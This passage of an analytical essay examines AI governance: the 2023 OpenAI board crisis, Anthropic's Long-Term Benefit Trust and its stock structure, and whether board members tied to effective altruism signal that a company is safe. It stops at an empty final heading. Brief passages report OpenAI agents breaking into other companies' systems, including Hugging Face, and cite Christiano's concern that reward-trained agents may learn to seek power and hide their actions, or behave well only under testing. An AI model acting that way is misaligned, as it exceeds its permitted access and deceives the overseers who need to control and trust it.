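Most early explanations centred on effective altruism. The Wall Street Journal's *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley—and Fueled the Blowup at OpenAI* (linked in Jayakumar, 2023) presented the firing as a sign of the movement's influence and of its view that AI development must slow down. The Daily Beast wrote that none of the events made sense without the belief that superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity. Semafor also gave the movement a central part in the "meltdown". Fortune (2023) was more careful and said it wasn't clear whether Sutskever belonged to the effective altruist camp.

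These explanations have some merit. Two of the four directors had strong ties to the movement, Toner had recently praised a competitor for its caution, and Sutskever was seriously worried about powerful AI. The merger talks are weaker evidence, though they may look suspicious given Toner's indirect links to Anthropic. In 2025 one of OpenAI's lawyers took Sutskever through those links, from Toner to Open Philanthropy, to Karnofsky, and then to Anthropic through Karnofsky's marriage. The talks came after the firing, when the board urgently needed someone to run the company, so they are better evidence of whom the directors trusted in a crisis than of why they fired Altman.

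Altman's side also had reason to promote the ideological explanation. McCauley testified that the directors had heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them about an "evil coup". *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an anonymous summary of a New Yorker investigation, reports that Altman's adviser Chris Lehane presented the firing as a coup by rogue effective altruists. The summary is weak evidence, but if it is accurate, some of the early coverage repeated one party's version of the dispute.

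The votes are a bigger problem for this explanation.

| Director who voted to dismiss Altman | Ties to effective altruism | After 22 November |
|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Former job at Open Philanthropy, then one at a centre it funds | Left the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Board of Effective Ventures | Left the board |
| Adam D'Angelo | Former colleague of Moskovitz and director of his company | Stayed on the board |
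| Ilya Sutskever | None documented, though he shared some of its fears about AI | Left the board |

If D'Angelo and Sutskever had voted no, the motion would have failed by four votes to two, assuming that Altman and Brockman also opposed it. D'Angelo ran a technology company, and the people who negotiated Altman's return accepted him on the new board. They would have been unlikely to accept a zealot. Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI and had recently agreed with Altman about Toner's paper. He also took the complaints to the independent directors.

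If the directors had wanted to slow AI down, we would also expect a fight over a particular model or release. They have complained about releases, but mostly about what Altman told them or failed to tell them. Lopatto (2026), who followed the trial for The Verge, reports that Toner found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. Toner wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing very little, and she concluded that Altman was not motivated to help it do its job. Shear, whom the board itself had hired, also denied that it fired Altman over a specific disagreement about safety.

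### Was it about candour?

Toner's explanation for firing Altman has been fairly consistent. Soon after she left, she said the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company", according to Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board*. In 2024 she accused Altman of concealing that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund and of giving the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. In testimony that jurors heard in 2026, she described "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and resistance to oversight, and said the decision had "no one single cause", according to Fortune (2026). McCauley spoke of "repeated crisis events" and a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty.

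Both women have an interest in this version, because dismissing a dishonest executive looks better than nearly wrecking a company over a theory. Evidence from people outside the movement is therefore more useful. Murati testified that Altman was sometimes deceptive and would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo that opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence, Reuters reported. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he worried it might leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the directors' discussions if he learned of them.

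The year of preparation shows that Sutskever had wanted Altman gone long before the Slack conversation about effective altruists, though that conversation may have affected the timing. Some observers had inferred in 2023 that it finally turned him against Altman by exposing the real reason for getting rid of Toner. People close to the board also told Time that the dispute over Toner's paper had not caused the firing.

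The memo had serious weaknesses. Sutskever got most or all of its screenshots from Murati, and he admitted that it hadn't occurred to him to check her claims with the other people involved. In one section, he accused Altman of lying about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed to go before OpenAI's safety board. Sutskever testified that he didn't know whether the model had gone before that board, and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He did not know of any director who had followed up his suggestions about whom to interview. He said the process was rushed because the board of directors was inexperienced.

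Several complaints about Altman that seem independent may therefore come from one person. If Murati was mistaken about an incident, Sutskever and the directors who relied on his memo were mistaken too. Still, Toner and McCauley also described their own dealings with Altman, and Toner said that the two executives' concerns had added to worries the board already had. Dario Amodei had compiled notes on Altman years earlier. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quoted the magazine's description of Amodei's and Sutskever's memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Amodei runs OpenAI's chief competitor, and Murati and Sutskever have both founded AI companies. But Sutskever still had a stake in OpenAI when he testified, so damaging the company would have cost him money.

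Altman disputes all this. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that when Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, he answered, "I believe so." When the lawyer suggested that business associates had called him a liar, Altman said he had heard people say that.

### The law firm's review

The departing directors had demanded an independent investigation as a condition of leaving. Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw it and hired the law firm WilmerHale, which held dozens of interviews and examined 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the firm had found a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the previous board (Fortune, 2024) but had concluded that his conduct did not require his removal. According to OpenAI, the firm also concluded that the decision to remove him did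 not stem from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

That last finding counts against the view that ideology was to blame, because OpenAI had little reason to favour its former directors. But the company also had a strong interest in telling customers and regulators that its chief executive hadn't been fired over safety. A loss of trust is compatible with almost any view of who was at fault, since a board can lose trust in a chief executive because he lied or because it misjudged him. Conduct can also justify a dismissal without requiring one.

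Outsiders can't check WilmerHale's findings because OpenAI released only a summary. In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow, one of the New Yorker's reporters, contrasted this with the firm's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which ran to hundreds of published pages. The New Yorker found that WilmerHale had produced no written report. Altman recalled that the new directors had received oral briefings, but someone involved disputed that.

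The trial did not settle the matter either, though it produced a good deal of sworn testimony about Altman's honesty. Musk had sued OpenAI over its change from a nonprofit to a profit-making business, and the firing came up only as evidence of how Altman ran it. On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had filed his suit too late. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the jury did not rule on the merits. The case then went to appeal with its main claims untested, according to Bloomberg Law.

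The evidence favours the directors' account of their motive, though it doesn't prove that Altman did everything they accused him of. Their beliefs about AI are still relevant. Toner testified that OpenAI's mission was "deeply related" to safety, according to Courthouse News, and McCauley worried about weak oversight at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". A director who expects a company to build something extremely dangerous will tolerate fewer evasions from the person running it, and may be more willing to risk the company. A board of investors with the same complaints might have hired a lawyer and given Altman a warning.

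But a director doesn't need to be an effective altruist to think that way. Schizer told the jury that no nonprofit board should accept incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, told the New Yorker that the board "was literally doing its job when it fired Sam".

### Why the board lost

Nobody seriously disputed that the directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not make anyone work for his replacement. OpenAI's value lay mostly in its researchers and engineers, and about 97 per cent of the staff threatened to leave.

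Everyone who signed the letter made the same threat, but affection for Altman wasn't the only reason to sign. Employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the firing put that sale at risk. The investor leading the deal wanted Altman back. Several employees had told the board that they feared retaliation from him, and it can't have been easy to be one of the 25 who didn't sign.

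Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to resign believable. Without it, those who resigned would have scattered across the industry and lost much of their stake in OpenAI. At Microsoft they could keep the same colleagues, the same boss and access to enormous computing power. By hiring them, Microsoft could have obtained most of what made OpenAI valuable without buying the company.

The offer also undermined Toner's argument about the mission. If a board believes its company has become dangerous and can't trust its leader, closing the company makes sense if the work then stops or at least slows down. But OpenAI's work would have moved to Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could supervise it. By the directors' own standards, that was probably worse than having Altman back at OpenAI with an investigation and some new directors to watch him.

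The directors weakened their own position. They believed they had the support of senior executives, and they weren't prepared for a revolt. Sutskever hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way. An early Semafor report suggested that the board hadn't consulted lawyers or communications specialists before acting. When staff asked for examples of Altman's dishonesty, the directors gave none, and people close to the directors later said they had felt bound by confidentiality. The directors had good reason to act quickly and in secret, since they expected Altman to use any warning to stop them. But the secrecy meant that employees heard from Altman's supporters before they heard any argument for firing him.

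A better-prepared board might have done better by commissioning an investigation first, lining up a successor who would stand by the decision, and publishing a few damaging examples on the first day. Even then, Microsoft would have had the money and the computers, and the staff would have worried about their shares. Jaan Tallinn, who has given millions to EA-linked causes, told Semafor at the time that the crisis showed the "fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that the world should not rely on them.

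### The directors who came next

Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, chaired the new board. Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him, and D'Angelo stayed. In March 2024 OpenAI added Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. They had far more experience of large organisations than Toner and McCauley, and none had made a career in AI safety.

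Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, testified that she had been worried because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. OpenAI later dissolved her team and offered its members the chance to find other jobs at the company, but she saw none that would let her continue the work, so she left.

Someone close to the departed directors told the New Yorker in 2023 that they were satisfied with the outcome, because OpenAI now had "new people who can stand up to" Altman. The new directors may have done so privately, but after WilmerHale finished its review, Taylor announced that they had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders for OpenAI, and Altman regained his board seat.

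## What has Anthropic's trust shown about effective altruists in corporate oversight?

Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI, and they designed a different way for outsiders to oversee an AI company. Trustees who own no part of Anthropic choose some of its directors, and the directors supervise management. On the weekend after OpenAI's board fired Altman, investors and clients kept asking Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. All five of the first trustees had some tie to effective altruism, though a few had only a slight one.

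### How the trust works

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh the public interest against profit. But normally only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so the public has no way to make them do so. Anthropic gave this as its reason for creating the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trust holds Class T stock, which has almost no financial value but carries the right to elect and remove certain directors.

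The trust's power was meant to grow. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who worked on the project as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it would first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic raised money so fast that by May 2024 it expected the trust to reach three seats that November instead of in 2027.

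Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. They receive advance notice of major corporate changes and can ask for information, although the company may withhold some of it, such as customers' confidential data. Anthropic and groups of long-standing stockholders can sue to enforce the trust. Morley and colleagues mention no such right for the public.

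TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reports that, according to a spokesperson, trustees can't dismiss the chief executive or any other Anthropic employee. The directors can, so trustees who wanted Dario Amodei gone would need to elect directors willing to remove him. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought something like the OpenAI crisis could happen there too. Israel's answer makes more sense as a prediction than as a statement of law, because the extra step makes a sudden dismissal less likely but doesn't rule it out.

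A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" for an experiment that might go wrong, and said the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power.

### The first five trustees

Anthropic's board picked the original trustees after a year of searching and interviews.

| Trustee | Job in 2023 | Tie to effective altruism | Left the trust |
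|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation | RAND took EA-linked money | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Head of the Alignment Research Center | Adviser to Open Philanthropy, whose money his centre took | April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action | GiveWell funded her charity | January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US | Ran organisations that exist to promote the movement | January 2026 |
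| Neil "Buddy" Shah | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Former GiveWell employee whose charity GiveWell also funded | Still its chair |

Robinson had by far the closest tie to the movement. He was chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism by the time he left the trust, so his job was to build the movement. Bahl ran a development charity that GiveWell's researchers considered a good use of money. Someone in her position can take that money without having a view on AI or effective altruism. Shah falls between them because he had worked at GiveWell. TheWrap named only Christiano and Robinson as trustees connected to the movement.

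Matheny stepped down to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left to become head of AI safety at the US government's new AI Safety Institute. That left Shah, Bahl and Robinson to run the trust alone until 2025. All three had worked for effective altruist organisations or led a charity that such organisations funded, but none was a specialist in AI safety.

The next trustees came from government and policy. Richard Fontaine, who joined in 2025, runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and Anthropic stressed his national security experience. In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, was joining and that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms. Cuéllar had helped lead a California working group on advanced AI models. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal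 Reserve, joined in July, and Anthropic (2026) emphasised his knowledge of how economies react to shocks.

None of the three came from an organisation in the movement, but they may still be concerned about AI. Bernanke had endorsed the book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. His appointment brought the trust to four members, and Anthropic planned to add a fifth, according to NDTV Profit's *Former Fed Chairman Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust*.

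### The directors they chose

In 2024 the trustees elected their first director, Jay Kreps, who ran the data software company Confluent. Luke Muehlhauser, the former director of MIRI and the board member most obviously tied to effective altruism, left at the same time to concentrate on his work at Open Philanthropy. The trustees didn't look for another director like him. In 2025 they chose Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House, joined the board in February 2026, and in April the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

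Anthropic said that Narasimhan's arrival gave trust-appointed directors a majority on the board. That requires four of the seven seats, but Anthropic had publicly credited the trust with appointing only three directors: Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan. The fourth may be Liddell, though his announcement didn't say who had chosen him. It may instead be Daniela Amodei, because some people who have studied the company's charter think her seat passed to the trust in November 2024 and the trustees left her in it. If the trust had appointed both, it would already have had a majority in February. If Amodei is the fourth, only three of the seven directors were outsiders whom the trust had picked. After Kreps left in May, the trust's appointees held three of the six remaining seats.

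The trustees were also slow to appoint a majority of the board. The trust was due to gain the right to do so in November 2024, but its appointees did not become a majority until 17 months later. Robinson and Bahl were trustees for most of that time, and Shah credited them with helping to appoint Kreps and Hastings. If the trustees had wanted to put effective altruists in charge of Anthropic, they could have found plenty of candidates at Open Philanthropy or the safety organisations it funds, but they chose much as an ordinary company's nominating committee might have.

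They may have had good reasons. OpenAI's inexperienced directors had lost, and a chief executive would find it harder to portray someone like Hastings as a naive ideologue. Narasimhan comes from an industry that can't sell a product until a regulator judges it safe, which is close to what many safety researchers want for AI. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that he and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee and that Hastings is the lead independent director.

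A less charitable explanation is that the trustees picked people whom management and investors would welcome. Experienced executives know how to question another executive, but they have spent their careers getting products to market. Their records don't show whether they would hold back a profitable model because of a danger that is hard to measure. Both explanations fit the appointments, and no public dispute between these directors and management has tested either explanation.

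### Is the trust powerless?

Critics who follow AI companies' governance began asking in 2024 whether the trust could do anything that stockholders disliked. They pointed out that Anthropic had said a supermajority of stockholders could override the trustees, but hadn't said how large it had to be or who held the votes. Stockholders might not need to use that power, since trustees who know they can lose their powers may avoid opposing them. The critics also thought Anthropic would have published the trust agreement if its terms were strong.

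Anthropic answered some of this. Israel said that Amazon and Google owned no voting shares, so they wouldn't count towards a supermajority. The shares FTX had bought also carried no votes. Investors with votes could still matter, and the company didn't explain how the votes were divided.

The company's charter, which anyone can request from the state of Delaware, was more reassuring. Under the version available in 2024, changing the charter to weaken the trust required approval from the stockholders and at least 75 per cent of the board. On a board of five that means four votes, so two directors loyal to the trust could block a change. One of the critics accepted that this would protect the trust well once it had elected three directors. But the rule covered only the charter, and the trust agreement is a separate document with its own amendment procedure.

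Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* puts the stockholders' threshold before November 2025 at 75 per cent of the voting power, but an automated check on the same page found that this was one of two alternative routes. In June 2026 Fortune reported on a paper that compared Anthropic's structure with OpenAI's and concluded that Anthropic's was the better model, even though a supermajority of its investors could terminate the trust.

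The trust has put several people on Anthropic's board, and "powerless" is too strong a word for it. But the trustees have chosen directors investors had little reason to oppose, so we have learned almost nothing about what would happen if they chose someone investors hated.

### The terms at the stock-market listing

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its prospectus set out five classes of stock, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

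| Class | Who holds it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One vote a share, 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few special matters |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote |
| N | Mostly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Almost no votes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors |

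The trust's single Class T share elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The founders' share outvotes everyone else's in elections for the other three. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. The trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes, but the four directors it elects can outvote the other three.

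If one of those four is a founder, the trust's majority depends on her vote in any dispute with management. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October prospectus, thezvi calls one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the others and concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The supermajority that worried critics in 2024 might have included outside investors, but the main threat to the trustees' independence now comes from inside the company.

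According to thezvi, employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Those who have pledged the most therefore have the most say among employees. Some of them probably took up giving through effective altruism, and they may influence Anthropic more through these votes than the movement's leaders did as trustees. But like OpenAI's staff in 2023, they may side with the chief executive if their shares are at risk.

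The trust has weakened one ordinary safeguard. Because it controls most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which doesn't need an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee.

The trustees could become much more powerful later. If the number of founders at the company stays below three for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' and employees' special shares disappear. The trust would then have the most power in the company, although thezvi thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

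### The pause pledge

In 2023 Anthropic said the trust could, for example, ensure that the company's leaders had reason to check new models for catastrophic risks rather than prioritize being first to market above all else. Anthropic faced that choice in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models become more dangerous. The earlier policy had pledged to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that the new version, in effect from 24 February, dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

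There is a serious argument for Anthropic's change. If one company stops while an equally advanced and less careful competitor continues, the dangerous model still gets built, and the careful company has less influence over what happens next. But companies are most tempted to neglect safety when the race is close, so the new policy removes the promise when people would most want it. Anthropic has held the same position since. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

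Little is known about the trust's part in rewriting the policy. Under an earlier version, Anthropic promised to give the trustees the results of its safety evaluations and a quarterly report on how well it was following the rules. *The Filing*, a blog post on thesythesis.ai, claims that the trust can also ask for outside reviews of the company's risk reports. Neither power is a veto. Nobody has said publicly whether the trustees asked for the change, accepted it or objected.

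Bahl and Robinson had left about five weeks earlier, but no evidence connects their departure with the new policy. In his parting statement, Robinson said he was impressed by how well the company's commitment to safety had lasted. By Anthropic's count, the trust's appointees were not yet a majority of the board. Kreps and Hastings were already on it, but neither has said what he thought of the change. If the trustees agreed to it, people with ties to effective altruism may have found the argument about competitors convincing, as many others in AI safety do. If they objected and lost, the critics were right about the trust's weakness. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the trustees' advice, if they gave any.

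## Is an effective altruist on a board evidence that a company is safe?

An effective altruist on a board can be evidence that a company is safe, but the evidence is weak. Outsiders see little of what happens inside an AI company, so they look for safety signals, observable facts that should raise their estimate that the company will act safely when doing so requires sacrifice. A director with ties to effective altruism is such a signal only if safe companies have these directors more often than unsafe companies do. A statement about how much a company values safety, for example, is almost worthless as evidence because any company can publish one.

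### How far should one director move an estimate?

Imagine a hundred AI companies that have each promised to hold back a dangerous model even if that costs them a lot of money. Suppose forty will keep the promise and sixty will break it (all numbers here are illustrative). With no other information, the chance that a given company will keep its promise is 40 per cent. Now suppose that 60 per cent of the companies that keep the promise have an EA-linked director, meaning someone who has worked for the movement's organisations or taken its funders' money, and that 40 per cent of the companies that break it have one too. That makes 24 companies with such a director in each group. Learning that a company has an EA-linked director therefore raises the estimate from 40 per cent to 24 in 48, or 50 per cent. For a company without one, the estimate falls to 16 in 52, or 31 per cent.

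The answer changes if companies appoint these directors to improve their reputations.

| Companies with an EA-linked director | Promise-keepers with one | Promise-breakers with one | Chance that a company with one keeps its promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of keepers, 40% of breakers | 24 | 24 | 50% |
| 60% of both, because both want the reputation | 24 | 36 | 40% |
| 60% of keepers, 80% of breakers, because breakers need the reputation more | 24 | 48 | 33% |

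In the second case the estimate stays where it started, and in the third the appointment is a bad sign.

Nobody knows the real percentages. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and the best-documented cases of EA-linked oversight are OpenAI and Anthropic. Two companies are too few to estimate a frequency from. Directors also choose which boards to join. Open Philanthropy wanted a board seat at OpenAI because it expected the company to be very important, and someone who fears a catastrophe has most reason to join the board of the company most likely to cause one. That would make EA-linked directors more common at dangerous companies even if no company cared about its reputation.

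A second director of the same kind adds less evidence than the first. If the two appointments were independent, the second would raise the estimate in the first row from 50 to 60 per cent. If the second director got the seat through a friendship with the first, the estimate should barely change.

### What such directors can offer

Some people with ties to the movement know a lot about the dangers of AI and have spent years on questions that an AI company's board ought to ask, such as whether a model might behave well only while people are testing it. A director from retail or banking may accept a good test result without knowing to ask this.

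They may also be more willing to give up money. Someone who has donated a tenth of her income for ten years has shown, at real cost to herself, that she cares about other things. But generosity can also make money harder to refuse. Suppose that a director plans to give her shares to charity, that holding back a model would cost her $10 million, and that she thinks $5,000 saves a life. For her, caution costs 2,000 lives, whereas a selfish director would lose only a bigger house. (Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX also promised to give away much of his fortune.)

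The best evidence that directors close to effective altruism will act against a chief executive is the OpenAI board's 2023 vote to fire Sam Altman. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had ties to the movement, voted to fire him, but so did two directors whose ties were weak or undocumented. The vote is therefore poor evidence that directors close to the movement oppose chief executives more often than others do.

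### Why the tie proves so little

Members of the movement choose their own causes, so membership doesn't even show that a director worries about AI. Running a development charity may have made Kanika Bahl, the former Anthropic trustee, an excellent judge of whether an organisation was meeting its goals, but it doesn't show outsiders that she understood AI or feared it. And nobody tests members' judgement before they take the pledge or go to a conference.

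Independence is a bigger problem. A director with friends in management may find it unpleasant to accuse them of carelessness, and one whose next job or grant depends on the same few funders may lose it by doing so. In February 2026, nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, according to Transformer, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. A trustee who belonged to that community could easily spend the weekend with the people whose work she was supposed to oversee.

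People who learned about AI risk in the same way may share mistakes. If a chief executive and a director both believe that a careful company has to stay at the front of the race, the director is unlikely to ask whether the company should drop out, though a director from outside the movement might.

Even a knowledgeable and independent director may lack the power to change a company's decisions. Her colleagues can outvote her, and she can resign in protest only once. They may also be able to remove her. At OpenAI in 2023, a majority of the board could remove a director without holding a meeting.

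### Who gains if Anthropic's shares rise?

The effective altruism movement now has a large financial interest in Anthropic. The company's seven founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion when Anthropic listed, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Anthropic also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares, worth $75 billion at the listing's $1.5 trillion valuation, into a Public Benefit Fund.

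Nobody knows how much of this will go to causes that effective altruists favour, but charities working on those causes have reason to hope for some of it. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* reported that the Financial Times had counted more than 60 current and former employees who had pledged at least a tenth of their income through Giving What We Can. Woo's *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* described philanthropies already talking to potential donors at AI companies before the listing.

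If Anthropic's share price fell by a tenth, the founders' pledge would be worth about $11 billion less. That is more than twice what Coefficient Giving had given away by March 2026, according to Transformer. A charity that hopes for some of the money therefore has a reason to avoid harming Anthropic, even if no donor asks it to keep quiet. Its researchers might go easy on Anthropic, criticise OpenAI more harshly, or support rules that Anthropic can follow more cheaply than its competitors. Dagens PS notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the founders can withdraw them. This gives charities another reason not to annoy the founders.

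The same conflict can affect oversight. Zach Robinson owned no part of Anthropic when he was a trustee, but he ran organisations whose purpose was to promote a movement that stood to gain if Anthropic's employees became rich. There is no evidence that this influenced him, but courts expect a judge with an interest in a case to withdraw even without proof of bias.

Defenders of the movement reply that some of Anthropic's harshest critics are effective altruists, which is true and suggests that the money has not silenced everyone. They also point out that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, early investors in Anthropic, donated their stake. The two no longer profit from it personally, but a charity that holds donated shares still gains when the price rises. A donor who sincerely fears an AI catastrophe should also want researchers to find problems at Anthropic, because a flattering report would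 not reduce the danger.

These are good replies to the claim that effective altruists can't be trusted on Anthropic at all. They are less reassuring to an outsider, because the critics who speak up may be the ones who don't need the money. Charities could reduce the conflict by selling donated shares quickly, and donors could let grantmakers with no stake in AI companies choose the recipients. Neither will help much at first, since many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. In the meantime, readers need to know who funds whom. Transformer, for example, discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.

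### Paul Christiano joins OpenAI's foundation

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He is a good test of the signal because it would be hard to find a better qualified candidate. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on evaluating advanced models for the US government. He has also been a trustee of Anthropic, and he is tied to effective altruism through Open Philanthropy, which he advised and which funded his Alignment Research Center. (None of this shows that he calls himself an effective altruist, and the foundation's announcement mentions his research and government work but not the movement.)

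The foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group, the company that builds and sells the models. Christiano is a full member of the foundation's board and of its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across both organisations. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining both boards, which overstates his position. Nine people, including Altman, sat on both boards when he arrived, and Christiano has about one vote in eleven at the foundation.

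He also remains a senior technical adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of models. The government has therefore lost his help with testing dangerous models, which is the expertise he brings to OpenAI.

In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

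Christiano reasoned that AI systems might soon do all the work of AI researchers, possibly within months and possibly not for several years. Each improvement would then make the systems better researchers, so the next could come faster. Companies also train their agents to collect as much reward as they can, which may teach the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. He put the risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years. Taken literally, those figures mean that if the world gets through the first year, the risk averages about 6 per cent a year over the next two. He warned that the figures express his beliefs and don't come from a precise model.

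Someone with these beliefs has a strong reason to join a company he considers unsafe if he thinks he can improve it. His presence is therefore compatible with OpenAI being either careful or reckless.

OpenAI's reasons are equally unclear. Its agents had recently broken into other companies' systems, and Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic the day before Christiano's statement, warning that companies might not be able to control what they were building. Appointing Christiano would have made sense whether OpenAI wanted to become safer or to calm its critics. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI nomina Paul Christiano nel comitato sicurezza modelli* noted that the appointment was valuable to OpenAI partly as a signal to outsiders.

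Christiano's statement is better evidence than his appointment. A company interested only in publicity would probably have chosen someone who didn't begin by saying it was on the wrong track. The press reported his warning, as Raj did in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. The foundation also praised Christiano as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. But leaders of AI companies were issuing their own warnings by then, so his did OpenAI less harm than it would have a few years earlier.

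People who work on AI safety disagreed about whether Christiano should have accepted. One researcher who had been affiliated with OpenAI resigned from Constellation, a centre for AI safety researchers where Christiano's ideas are influential. He thought that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including him, to behave with less integrity, and that Christiano had in effect agreed not to speak frankly about AI companies. Another critic considered it unethical to do technical work for OpenAI but found a seat on the safety committee defensible, and trusted Christiano to resign and say why if the seat turned out to be useless. Others thought some people should work inside powerful institutions, even if that means saying less in public, while others stay outside and speak freely.

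A specific doubt about whether Christiano would speak out came up in the same discussion. He confirmed that when he left OpenAI in 2021 he signed its standard agreement, which included a promise not to disparage the company, and that he had never addressed this publicly. He also said he owns no OpenAI shares. One commenter who had taken the doubt seriously found his explanation reasonable. Still, outsiders learned about the promise five years later, which is a good reason for them to rely on what they can check.

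### A safety expert without the label

Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, is a useful comparison. He directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and works mainly on AI safety. He joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and, like Christiano, has a vote on the foundation's board but is only an observer on the company's. His standing comes from his academic research, so he would have been a plausible choice even if effective altruism had never existed.

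Christiano's ties to the effective altruism movement give outsiders no reason to trust him more than Kolter. His years of work on how a model might deceive its developers are relevant to the committee, but an expert with the same experience and no such ties would be just as useful. Being outside the movement doesn't free Kolter from conflicts of interest, since he co-founded Gray Swan AI, a security company that has helped protect models for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

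Kolter chaired the committee when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that he had not commented publicly on the recent incidents by the time Christiano joined, and that OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked for Kolter's view of the company's approach to safety. He may have pushed management hard in private, but an outsider can't tell a chair who does that from one who does nothing.

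### Stronger signals

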